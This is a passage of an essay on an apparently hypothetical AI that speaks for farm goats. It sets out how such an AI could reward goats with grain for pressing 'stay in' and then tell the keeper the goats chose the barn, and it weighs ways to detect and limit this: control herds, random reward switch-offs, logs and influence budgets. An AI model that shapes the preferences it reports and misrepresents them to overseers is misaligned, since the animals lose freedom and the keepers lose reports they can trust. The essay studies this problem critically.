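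That difficulty returns when we apply the test to goats. If a goat can never know why it wants anything, then its liking for hay is as suspect as its liking for the barn, and the test can't show which preferences the feeder shaped. In *Working with and for Animals*, Nussbaum (2017) notes that autonomy typically means being able to criticise one's desires in the light of higher principles, and she doubts that it applies even to chimpanzees. *Which animals realize which types of subjective welfare* suggests that mammals in particular may have preferences that resemble beliefs, but a goat would need more than that to ask where its preferences came from.

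Reflection isn't always a good guide in people either. Colburn recounts the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Friedman suggests that the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and revised her wish to be obedient. If Friedman is right, a goat's wants are not second-rate merely because the goat has never reflected on them.

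A less demanding kind of autonomy does apply to animals. In *Animal Capabilities and Freedom in the City*, Delon assumes that sentient animals can exercise some control over what they do, when, where and with whom, and that this control matters to them. He adds that freedom can be a means to goods that nobody could identify in advance. This is a reason to object to the feeder even if the barn supplies everything the keeper can think of. A goat roaming the yard may find a plant to eat or a place to lie that the keeper would never have thought to provide.

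So for animals, Elster's question about where a preference came from narrows to whether something has taken control away from them. Accounts based on flourishing apply better to animals, because they do not depend on what the animal thinks of its own wants. But somebody has to decide what flourishing means for a goat, and Nussbaum concedes that people know relatively little about what makes a good life for each kind of animal and are strongly biased in favour of their own power.

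### No goat without a history

All these accounts treat some preferences as more the animal's own than others. A sceptic can reply that something has shaped every preference. People have bred goats for about ten thousand years, partly for tameness. Kids learn from their mothers what to eat and whom to fear, and bottle-fed kids grow up friendlier to people than kids that people leave alone. If the goats have never had an unshaped preference, the feeder seems only to add one more influence.

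Wild animals don't provide a neutral baseline either. Beckman, Richey and Rosenthal (2022), in *Behavioral responses of wild animals to anthropogenic change*, observe that human activity affects nearly all life on earth. Even the full song that zookeepers taught regent honeyeaters had already vanished from the wild. Delon describes ducks that grow tame and depend on people for food. He also cites research in which coyotes living in close contact with people had litters that were each bolder than the last.

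The objection is correct about history, but it proves less than it seems to. Nussbaum describes an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that laws help to create people's preferences, so we can't justify the laws simply by pointing to those preferences. The argument doesn't require anyone to imagine people who have never lived under laws. In the same way, nobody can justify the feeder by pointing to button presses that the feeder produced, even if many other things have also influenced the goats.

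We still need some way to tell which influences are objectionable. One is to compare the goats with how they would be if they had the same breeding, mothers and keeper but no AI or feeder. This doesn't require a goat that is wild or untouched by humans. The comparison shows whether the advocate changed the goats' preferences, but not whether the change was bad. If the goats had lived in a dark shed until an AI persuaded the keeper to build a yard, their new love of the yard would count as the advocate's influence too.

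Another way is to judge how the preference was formed. A goat that finds the barn warm has learned something about the barn, while grain that follows a button press teaches it nothing about being indoors. A rule that only rewards belonging to the option itself may influence the choice would forbid most animal training, which uses food to teach lessons that have nothing to do with food. It would also permit an AI to put goats off the yard by opening it only on rainy days, since they would be learning from real experience of the yard.

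### Blind chickens

The remaining reply is to object to shaping only if it leaves the animals worse off. In a 2008 paper, the philosopher Paul Thompson described a case that is hard for this view. Some hens are blind from birth because of a genetic mutation, and they seem to cope with crowding better than sighted hens do. If farms are going to crowd their hens anyway, they could reduce suffering by keeping only blind ones. Thompson expected most people to find this repugnant, but he had trouble saying what was wrong with it. The blind hens don't long to see, and we can't say they would have been better off with sight, because the farm would have kept different hens instead.

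The philosopher John Hadley argues that "disenhanced" animals, which have been altered to lack some ability, will still have preferences unless someone makes them completely unconscious, and that these preferences can give them moral claims on us. A calm, blind hen may still want to scratch in litter or get away from a neighbour. This is a good reason to check what such hens want before calling them content. It doesn't solve the problem in principle, because a breeder could try to remove those wants too.

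The capabilities approach explains the repugnance more directly. Seeing is part of how hens live, so a blind hen has an impoverished life even if she doesn't miss her sight. This view requires us to accept that a creature can be deprived without ever feeling it. The standard for a good hen's life must also stay fixed while breeders change the animal, or a hundred generations of blind hens would make blindness characteristic of hens. Nussbaum says that people should evaluate a species' way of life and not simply copy it from nature. That helps keep the standard fixed, but it also leaves the final judgment to people, including those who profit from crowding hens.

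The goats are an easier case than the hens. They existed before the feeder and wanted the yard, so we can point to particular goats that lost something. They still have the legs and eyes to enjoy the yard if they get used to it again. If they would be happier there, the feeder fails even a test that counts only feelings.

Under that test, keeping the goats indoors is acceptable only if they are really as happy there as they would have been outside. If they are, we could accept the result or insist, as Nussbaum and Delon do, that movement and control still matter. The second answer seems safer, if only because the people judging the goats' happiness may also be the ones who save money by keeping them indoors.

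### Leaving the door open

An advocate can respect a shaped preference without treating it as a reason to take options away. The advocate should let contented goats stay in the barn, because driving them into the yard every morning would frighten them for the sake of a wish they no longer have. But their preference doesn't justify the keeper closing the yard, selling the land or building the next barn without a yard.

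This is how the capabilities approach treats people. Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* explains that individuals needn't use a capability but should always be able to use it. In the barn, the door would stay open in reasonable weather whatever the goats pressed. Leaving it open would waste some of the keeper's time checking a fence if the feeder hadn't shaped the goats' preference for the barn. But if the feeder had created that preference, shutting the door would deprive the goats of the yard, and their kids would never discover it.

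No keeper can leave every option available, and an AI would still have to rank the ones that cost money. The yard should rank well above a second flavour of hay, for example, because it serves several needs at once.

### A representative that helps to make the wish

The advocate also claims to represent the goats, and political theorists disagree about whether anyone can. *The open society and its animals* (Vink, 2019) describes the dispute. Hanna Pitkin held that people can be represented formally only if they have a will of their own and can judge their representatives. She thought anyone else is in someone's care, as children are in their parents' care. Joel Feinberg replied that there is no logical reason why a principal must give instructions. Courts let trustees and lawyers act for small children, who can't direct them. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren added that a representative without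 instructions must at least be able to make "better than random" judgements about the principal's interests.

Vink's conclusion that trustees could represent animals seems right but incomplete. An AI advocate could appear to pass Kavka and Warren's test by training the goats to press "stay in", because it would then predict their presses almost perfectly. To actually pass, it would have to be right about their interests, which are harder to measure.

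Two more recent theorists deny that representatives merely pass on wishes that already exist. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward treats representation as a claim with five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a picture of some real group, the referent. In the barn, the AI is both the maker and the subject, since it offers itself as the one that speaks for the herd. The object is "goats that like the barn", the referent is the animals themselves, and the audience is the keeper. A politician who claims to speak for "hard-working families" also offers a picture, but members of those families can hear the claim and reject it, which the goats can't do because they are never in the audience.

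Lisa Disch drew on evidence that voters form many of their opinions by listening to politicians and parties. In a 2011 article she argued that we therefore can't judge representatives by whether they follow wishes that people already had. She asked instead whether the process invites objections from the people represented. On this view a representative may influence constituents without betraying them, as long as they can answer back. Constituents can hear a rival, organise a protest or vote for someone else.

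Goats do object, by bleating, pushing at gates and refusing to move. But if the advocate that shaped their preferences is also the only one interpreting these signals, it controls both what the goats want and how their objections are understood.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka are more optimistic about what animals can contribute. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals should be fellow citizens of the societies that people brought them into. They borrow the idea of dependent agency from work on people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can often express what matters to them with the help of someone who knows them well. If this is right, a preference can be an animal's own even if it formed in a relationship with a person. Donaldson and Kymlicka also accept that animals who live with people must learn some rules, as children do, but they are much warier of training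 that moulds an animal to do a job for people.

Their view fits a goat with an attentive keeper better than a goat with a feeder. A companion who knows one goat can notice that it has gone quiet, offer it something else and change her mind. An AI could perhaps learn to do that too, but a farm that bought the system to save work would have little reason to make it look for new wishes. Nussbaum would also be wary of the buttons. She calls an ape's use of sign language a "pet trick", because apes sign for people and don't do it when living apart from them. That seems too harsh if pressing a button really opens a door, but it is a reason to give the way goats behave among themselves at least as much weight as their button presses.

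Others would keep animals out of representative politics altogether. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024), in *Representing Animals*, argue that one person may speak for another only if the two have a close connection, the speaker knows the other well, and we can be confident that the speaker acts in the other's interests. Parents usually qualify, but elected representatives of animals would not. Anyone can claim to be the real friend of an animal. In Portugal, bullfighters say that they represent the bull, which in their view feels excitement in the ring and no pain. (Breeders have selected fighting bulls for aggression over many generations, so the bull's eagerness to charge is partly the industry's own work.)

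Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan would rather give animals constitutional rights than have people vote on their behalf. They say most animals would do best if people left them alone. Barn goats can't easily live that way, and a constitution won't settle whether they should go out this morning. But some protections that no report can override would still help them. If goats had a right to regular time outdoors, the AI would gain much less by teaching them to press "stay in".

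### Teaching a goat to lift its foot

Some shaping calls for less suspicion. Goats on soft ground need their hooves trimmed, and most dislike it. A keeper can reward a goat first for letting her touch its leg, then for lifting the foot, and finally for holding still while she trims. Zoos train animals in the same way to accept injections and blood tests. This is convenient for the keeper, but it is also good for the animal. An interviewee in *Listen to Us*, a study of who may speak for animals, says she has her dog vaccinated only because it is for the dog's own good, and the same defence works for training like this.

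A second example shows that benefit isn't the whole explanation. Suppose a keeper uses grain to teach her goats to come into the barn at dusk, because wild dogs hunt nearby. She uses the same reward as the AI's feeder and gets almost the same behaviour.

| What the goat learns | What it gains besides the food | What people take its behaviour to show | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
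| To hold up a foot for trimming | Healthy hooves, and less force from the keeper | That it knows the routine | The keeper stops and tries again later |
| To come in at dusk | Safety from wild dogs | That it knows the routine | The keeper fetches it |
| To press "stay in" | Very little on a dry day | That it prefers the barn | The yard door usually stays shut anyway |

The keeper who brings her goats in at dusk restricts their freedom and openly overrules any that would rather stay out. But she gives a reason that other people can check, such as tracks by the fence, and she lets the goats out again in the morning. She also doesn't claim that the goats asked to come in. The AI uses its feeder to reduce the goats' time in the yard and then reports the result as their own request, so the keeper who reads the report has no reason to look for a justification.

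Honesty alone wouldn't justify the feeder. If a farm announced that it was training its goats to stay indoors to save on fencing, nobody would be misled, but the goats would still lose the yard and get nothing they needed in return. A benefit to the goats wouldn't justify every method either, since a keeper could get a goat to hold up its foot by hitting it whenever it moved.

Some cases remain hard to judge. Nussbaum describes how the Bronx Zoo gave a tiger a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance imitate a gazelle's. She approves, because a tiger can suffer if it never uses its hunting abilities, but killing small animals has no value in itself. The ball is also cheap, and the evidence for it is that the tiger "seems satisfied", which a keeper could equally say of goats lying quietly in a barn. Giving the tiger a ball is easier to justify than keeping the goats inside, because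 the tiger would kill a live gazelle, whereas no other animal suffers if the goats go outside.

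## How could the shaping be detected or prevented?

Goats lying quietly in a barn look much the same whether an AI has served them well or trained them to expect little. The AI's own records can't show which happened, because they cover only goats it has already influenced. The obvious test is to compare those goats with some it has never dealt with.

### A herd the advocate has never met

A hypothetical farm has 40 young goats that have never seen a feeder. Before the AI arrives, the farmer draws lots to assign 20 goats to a barn that will have the AI, its buttons and its feeder, and 20 to an identical barn without them. Six months later, both groups spend several days getting used to a third barn with a good yard. This barn has no buttons, because only half the goats would know how to use them. Then, on a dry morning, someone who doesn't know which goats lived with the AI opens the door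 for each goat in turn and records what it does.

Sixteen of the 20 unexposed goats choose the yard, against six of the 20 exposed ones. That is 80% against 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance tends to move such a gap, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.136

or 13.6 points. Going about two standard errors in each direction gives a rough 95% interval of 23 to 77 points. The system has probably changed what the goats do, but the change could be moderate or very large.

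This interval is too narrow if goats that live together copy one another. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the squared standard error by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of goats that share a barn and *ρ* measures how alike barn-mates are, from 0 for strangers to 1 for perfect copies. With 20 goats to a barn and a *ρ* of 0.2, the result is 4.8, so 20 goats provide about as much information as four independent ones. The interval then runs from −8 to an impossible 108 points, and the farmer can't rule out that the AI did nothing. Spreading the same 40 goats over ten separate pens of four, half of them with an AI, would narrow it to about 16 to 84.

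Slow drift is hard to detect early. In the earlier example of monthly retraining, the share of mornings on which goats pressed "yard" fell from 70% to 63% in the first month and to 20% within a year. If the goats' choices at the door changed by the same amounts, the farmer would need roughly 700 independent goats in each group for a good chance of noticing the first month's drop. After a year, a dozen in each group would be enough if the unexposed goats had stayed at 70%.

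A small gap between the groups would not rule out shaping by the AI. If both came from a herd that had lived with a feeder for years, they might have learned from their mothers to stay in, leaving the experiment without an unshaped comparison group. The habit could also spread during the study. Suppose the groups met at a shared fence, and copying reduced the share of unexposed goats that went out from 80% to 50%. The gap would shrink to 20 points, with an interval from about −10 to 50, even though the AI's influence had grown. For wild animals, the comparison group has to live out of earshot of any loudspeaker, which is practical for warblers but nearly impossible for whales.

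Even a clear gap could have more than one cause. The grain may have changed the goats, or the AI may have opened the yard only on wet days. The test also can't distinguish between goats that have stopped wanting the yard and goats that have learned to expect a bad one.

### Switching the rewards off at random

A farm with only one herd can compare how the same goats behave with and without the AI controlling the feeder. Every fortnight, someone outside the company that runs the AI tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the AI controls the feeder as usual, and if it lands tails, the goats get the same amount of grain at fixed hours, whatever they press. Without the coin toss, the AI or the keeper might switch the rewards off in wet weather, when the goats want to stay in anyway.

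If the goats press "stay in" much more in the fortnights with rewards, the feeder is influencing them. If they press it equally often with and without rewards, the result is ambiguous, because a trained habit takes time to fade once the rewards stop, and a liking for the barn that the goats acquired from the grain could outlast many fortnights without it. Random reward periods are therefore better at detecting an influence that depends on continued rewards than one that persists without them.

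The coin could also pick one morning in ten when the keeper would open the door to the yard even though the goats had pressed "stay in". If most of them then walked out, the AI's report for that morning would have been misleading. This check takes little effort, and it gives the goats recent experience of the yard, which makes their later choices better informed.

### Measures that the score leaves out

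The keeper could check the AI's reports against measures that don't count toward its score, since the AI can't improve its score by influencing them. For the goats, these could include a vet's notes on their health, stress hormones in their hair, or how hard they push against a weighted gate to get out. Goats that seldom walk on hard ground also tend to need their hooves trimmed more often. If the share of granted requests rose from 30% to 95% while overgrown hooves became more common, the keeper would have reason to doubt the reports.

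These measures protect the goats only as long as developers keep the measures out of the AI's training. An AI rewarded for low stress hormones could find the easiest way to lower them, which might be to make the goats' lives duller. Stress hormones are also ambiguous, since they can rise when an animal is excited. Most health measures detect harm rather than shaping, so a healthy, calm goat may still have learned from a feeder what to ask for.

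The effects may take years to appear. *A call for CARE in animal behaviour* proposes ethical standards for behaviour research, including that researchers evaluate both the short-term and long-term impacts of their studies. An advocate that stays in a barn for a goat's whole life needs this evaluation at least as much as a month-long experiment does.

### What the log should contain

Most of the goats' training would be visible in a complete log. It would have to include every sound the AI played, every reward, every request it passed on or held back, the weather, and the version of the software. From this, an inspector could calculate

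share of "stay in" presses followed by grain − share of "yard" presses followed by grain

If grain followed 60% of "stay in" presses and 10% of "yard" presses, the 50-point difference would be evidence of a training schedule, even if nobody had written one. The inspector would need to make the same comparison for the door, with wet and dry days counted separately, to catch an AI that grants half the requests but only in the rain.

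Developers can also use a log to tell whether the goats have changed or the AI that interprets them has. They would keep the original model and the original recordings. If the original model finds fewer requests for the yard in new recordings than it found in the original ones, the goats are probably signalling differently. If the new model finds fewer requests in the original recordings than the original model did, the interpretation has changed.

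The log would still miss preferences that formed without any reward after a press, as when kids copy their mothers. If the AI's owner keeps the only copy, nobody else can check that the log is complete.

### Taking the feeder away

The simplest way to prevent shaping is to build an advocate that only listens to animals. Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral* says most current projects already focus on listening instead of talking back. Playing sounds can hurt animals even when nobody wants to train them. Mongabay's *Scientists call for ethics rules as AI fuels animal communication research* (2026) describes researchers playing a dead elephant's call. Her family searched for her, and her daughter called for days.

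If the advocate only listens, researchers lose playback, the most direct test of what a call means, so the advocate may stay wrong for longer. Some researchers also want to do more than listen. Greenwood reports that Elie's work on zebra finch calls won the 2026 Coller Dolittle Prize, which is for progress towards two-way communication. An advocate that only listens can still shape the goats by sending the keeper slanted reports.

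A farm that needs a feeder can separate it from the interpreter. One company would interpret the goats' signals, while the keeper or another company fed them on a timetable that ignored the buttons. Some grain would still fall after a press, but it would favour neither answer. The mathematical model in *Constructive Alignment* separates the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, which people choose. In the barn, the AI might decide when to drop grain, while people decide to hang the feeder beside the buttons and offer only two words, "yard" and "stay in". It therefore helps to track who controls what, because removing the AI's control over grain would not correct any bias in the buttons.

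Separation costs money and makes the system less responsive, because a feeder that doesn't respond to the buttons won't feed a hungry goat when it presses one. Separation can also fail if the keeper pays both companies and renews their contracts only when the herd is easy to manage, since both then have a reason to make "stay in" more common.

Developers could also stop training the AI on the animals' reactions. They would train it on recordings of goats never exposed to such an AI, then stop updating it. This would keep the AI from learning which feeder timings produce convenient requests, and keep new models from learning from goats that older models have changed. But the AI would also keep making the same mistakes. If one goat had an unusual bleat for "I'm hurt", the AI could misinterpret it every day of that goat's life, however clearly the goat reacted. As a compromise, people could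 correct the model using test results from outside the barn, but this is slower and needs skilled staff.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon is easier, since developers only need to change how far into the future rewards count toward its score. This discourages shaping that is rewarded only later, but it doesn't stop influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

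An AI advocate that looks only one day ahead would serve the animals poorly in other ways. If the goats had become nervous of the yard and needed four uneasy mornings there before they enjoyed it again, the AI would never recommend the first morning. It also wouldn't recommend teaching a goat to lift its foot for trimming, because the benefit comes weeks after the effort.

### Eight ways to judge the goats' days

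All these designs limit what the AI can do. One could instead try to change what it aims for, so that it had nothing to gain from shaping. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve someone whose preferences can change. Translated to the barn, they look like this:

| Definition | How the AI's work would count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each day by what the goats want that day | Rewards making their wants easier to satisfy |
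| Final | Every day by what the goats want at the end | Rewards almost any influence that the goats end up approving of |
| Myopic | Only today, by what the goats want today | Still rewards influence that works at once |
| Initial | Every day by what the goats wanted at the start | Can lock old wants in |
| Privileged | Every day by the wants that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose them |
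| Natural shifts | Each day by what the goats would have wanted without the AI | Gives up on better wants that the AI could help them develop |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the AI must leave the goats' wants on the course they would have taken without it | May allow little except doing nothing |
| ParetoUD | Only actions that no version of the goats would think worse than doing nothing | May allow little except doing nothing |

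The real-time, final and myopic definitions use preferences that the AI can affect. The final definition is the most permissive, because it uses only the goats' preferences on the last day, which the AI may have changed completely by then. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final definition, since people judge an answer after reading it.

The initial and privileged definitions keep the standard fixed, but serving a fixed want can itself change an animal, as it changed the would-be poet in the earlier example. The natural-shifts definition allows the standard to change, and has the same problem. The constrained version solves this by adding a ban on influence, but that makes the AI very cautious.

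ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that

expected score of the AI's policy, judged by *θ* ≥ expected score of doing nothing, judged by *θ*

for every set of preferences *θ* that the principal could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for some *θ* without making things worse for another. Imagine that the goats could become yard-lovers or barn-lovers. Training them to stay in fails the test, because yard-lovers would lose by it. Driving them out every morning fails because barn-lovers would lose. But opening the door and letting them choose passes, as long as the barn stays warm.

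That result is attractive and agrees with the case for leaving the door open whatever the goats press, but it is fragile. Under the test, any preference the goats could reach can rule out a policy, including preferences that only harsh training could produce. If the AI could teach goats to dread an open door, the test could rule out ever opening one, even if the AI never taught them that. In several of the researchers' examples, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

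Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either risk unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. They reached this conclusion even while assuming that the AI already knows what people want and how their preferences change, which nobody can assume about goats. They also show that changing the story behind an example can reverse our judgement of it, even when the numbers stay the same. The same mathematics could describe teaching a goat to accept hoof trimming and teaching it to stay indoors, so designers can't rely on a formula to choose between them. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

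Doing nothing is also hard to define for an AI advocate that runs a barn. An inactive AI keeps the goats in if the door stays shut until the AI opens it, and starves them if the AI controls all their food.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* replaces doing nothing with a reference policy, a way of treating the principal that people choose for comparison. It then limits how far the AI may move preferences away from where the reference would have left them. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two on day *t*, the rules are

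Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*n*) ≤ *B*

Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* on every day

where *B* is the total budget and *δ* is the step limit. The paper sets no values for either.

For the goats, the distance could be the difference in how often they choose the yard on dry mornings. Suppose the total limit *B* is 100 points over 30 days and the step limit *δ* is 10 points. An AI that moves the goats away from the reference by one point a day breaks the step limit on day 11. At half a point a day, it exceeds the total limit on day 20, one day before it would break the step limit. A steady gap of three points adds up to 90 over the 30 days, so it is allowed.

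As written, the step limit caps the size of the gap, although the paper describes it as a way to control the speed of change. The gap could grow from zero to ten points overnight without exceeding the limit. Limiting the speed would require comparing each day's gap with the previous day's.

Measurement is a more serious problem. With 20 goats in each group, the door test had an uncertainty of about 27 points either way, so nobody could enforce a ten-point limit. The farm would need many more goats or many repeated tests, and repeated tests may change the goats. *Constructive Alignment* makes this point about people, whose answers depend partly on how someone asks. The budget would also have to apply to each goat separately, in case the AI trained only a few.

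Everything then depends on the reference. The paper suggests that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while an educational AI might answer to the standard of a human tutor. For an animal there are several candidates:

- **The same barn without the AI.** This isolates the AI's effect, but if the keeper seldom opened the yard, the reference goats may have given up on it too.
- **Wild or feral relatives.** They show what the species does when people don't manage it, but domestic goats have different bodies, breeding and dangers to deal with.
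- **A similar herd with an attentive keeper and a door that is usually open.** This resembles the human tutor, but people have to decide what counts as attentive.

The third seems best for goats, because a farm could keep such a herd and measure it. For wild animals, the nearest equivalent would be a similar population that hears no playback. Any reference has to stay fixed, because if the farm reset it every month, the budget would allow the same slow drift as monthly retraining.

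A budget also counts good and bad changes alike, so teaching frightened goats to enjoy the yard would use it up. *Constructive Alignment* adds other limits that partly make up for this. One is that the AI should not, on average, make a person's factual beliefs less accurate. For goats, this would forbid opening the yard only in the rain, because they would form a false picture of what the yard is usually like. Another requires the AI to keep more options open the less certain it is about what someone wants. An advocate would have to give this a lot of weight, because it would nearly always be very uncertain about what an animal wants. A further limit, that people should endorse the result when they look back, has no obvious equivalent for a goat.

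### Rules for those who build advocates

The rules that come closest to this problem are voluntary. The More-Than-Human Life (MOTH) Program at New York University, which Rodríguez-Garavito founded, developed draft principles and discussed them with scientists at a workshop that it held with Project CETI in November 2024. A year later it published the PEPP Framework, which the MOTH Program's *Technology & Ecology* describes as twelve legal and ethical principles under four headings. Bioneers summarises what each heading asks of people who develop or use the technology:

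- **Prepare:** set up sound research methods and ethical oversight before using it.
- **Engage:** consult widely, including conservation experts and Indigenous knowledge holders.
- **Prevent:** take precautions when the effects are uncertain, and make whoever introduces a risk justify it.
- **Protect:** put the animals' autonomy, dignity and best interests at the centre.

Shifting the burden of justification to the company could help in the goat barn. The company would have to show that the feeder wasn't training the goats, rather than leaving a suspicious keeper to prove that it was. That would give the company a reason to pay for an unexposed herd.

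An earlier draft came even closer to addressing shaping. OpenGlobalRights' *Listening to the more-than-human world* says one of the draft's 18 principles was on autonomy. Under that principle, the technology must not restrict animals' ability to direct their own lives, free from undue interference, manipulation or control. Animals should take part voluntarily, and people should stop at signs of coercion, unwillingness or distress.

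Signs of unwillingness are a weak safeguard because successful shaping removes them. A goat that goes to the "stay in" button to get grain looks willing to stay in. The draft's principle on best interests would be more useful. Under it, developers should consult independent experts, consider long-term effects, and change or halt a plan that puts the animals' interests at risk.

PEPP is voluntary. Gruber told Mongabay that shared standards now could make enforceable international guidelines feasible later, and according to the framework, many human rights standards also began as non-binding principles. In the meantime, a dairy or goat farm that bought an AI to save labour would have little reason to adopt PEPP.

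According to OpenGlobalRights, no laws or principles govern these technologies apart from oversight by the committees that review animal research at American institutions. This is true of the technology itself, but older laws cover some of what an advocate might do with it. In the United States, feeding wild dolphins is illegal, and scientists generally need a federal permit to play sounds to wild marine mammals. National parks ban feeding wildlife or intentionally disturbing it. These rules apply to the people who operate an AI with a loudspeaker or a feeder.

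Such permits deal with the immediate act. An official may ask how loud a sound is or how many whales will hear it, but those questions don't cover whether an AI will learn from the whales' replies and change what it plays next. The main American law on animal research, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes farm animals that people use for food or to study better ways of managing them, so a farmer needs no permit to give a goat grain after it presses a button.

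AI law is mostly about people. *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* notes that a checklist by an advisory group to the European Commission includes a question about risks to animals, but the draft AI Act at the time didn't seem to mention animals. The final Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative AI systems that distort the behaviour of "a person" and cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a developer can't avoid it by saying that nobody planned the distortion. A similar rule for animals would cover an AI that learned, during its own training, to shape the behaviour of goats. No law or framework appears to deal specifically with an AI that trains the animals it interprets.

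### Who could challenge an advocate?

Goats can't take an advocate to court, and people would struggle to do so for them. In 2004 an American appeals court dismissed a case that a lawyer had brought in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises against the navy's use of sonar. The judges held that the relevant laws didn't allow animals to sue, though they saw nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from changing that. An animal charity can sometimes sue in its own name, but it usually has to show that it or its members have suffered an injury.

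The keeper could complain that the reports were misleading, or cancel the contract, but the keeper benefits from goats that ask to stay in. An animal welfare inspector is more independent and can act if the goats are ill or suffering, but may find nothing wrong with a herd that is healthy, calm and indoors. Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals* relays a warning that translation devices could obscure suffering on factory farms, and an inspector who relied on the advocate's reports could miss suffering in the same way.

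A rival interpreter could help, particularly one trained only on unexposed goats and owned by someone who earned nothing from the farm's savings. If the two systems interpreted a morning's bleating differently, someone would have a reason to open the door and check. Agreement would be less informative, since both systems might have been trained on the same recordings and make the same mistakes. A farm could also give an outside vet the right to read the log, test the goats at an open door and switch off the feeder, though at present this would be voluntary.
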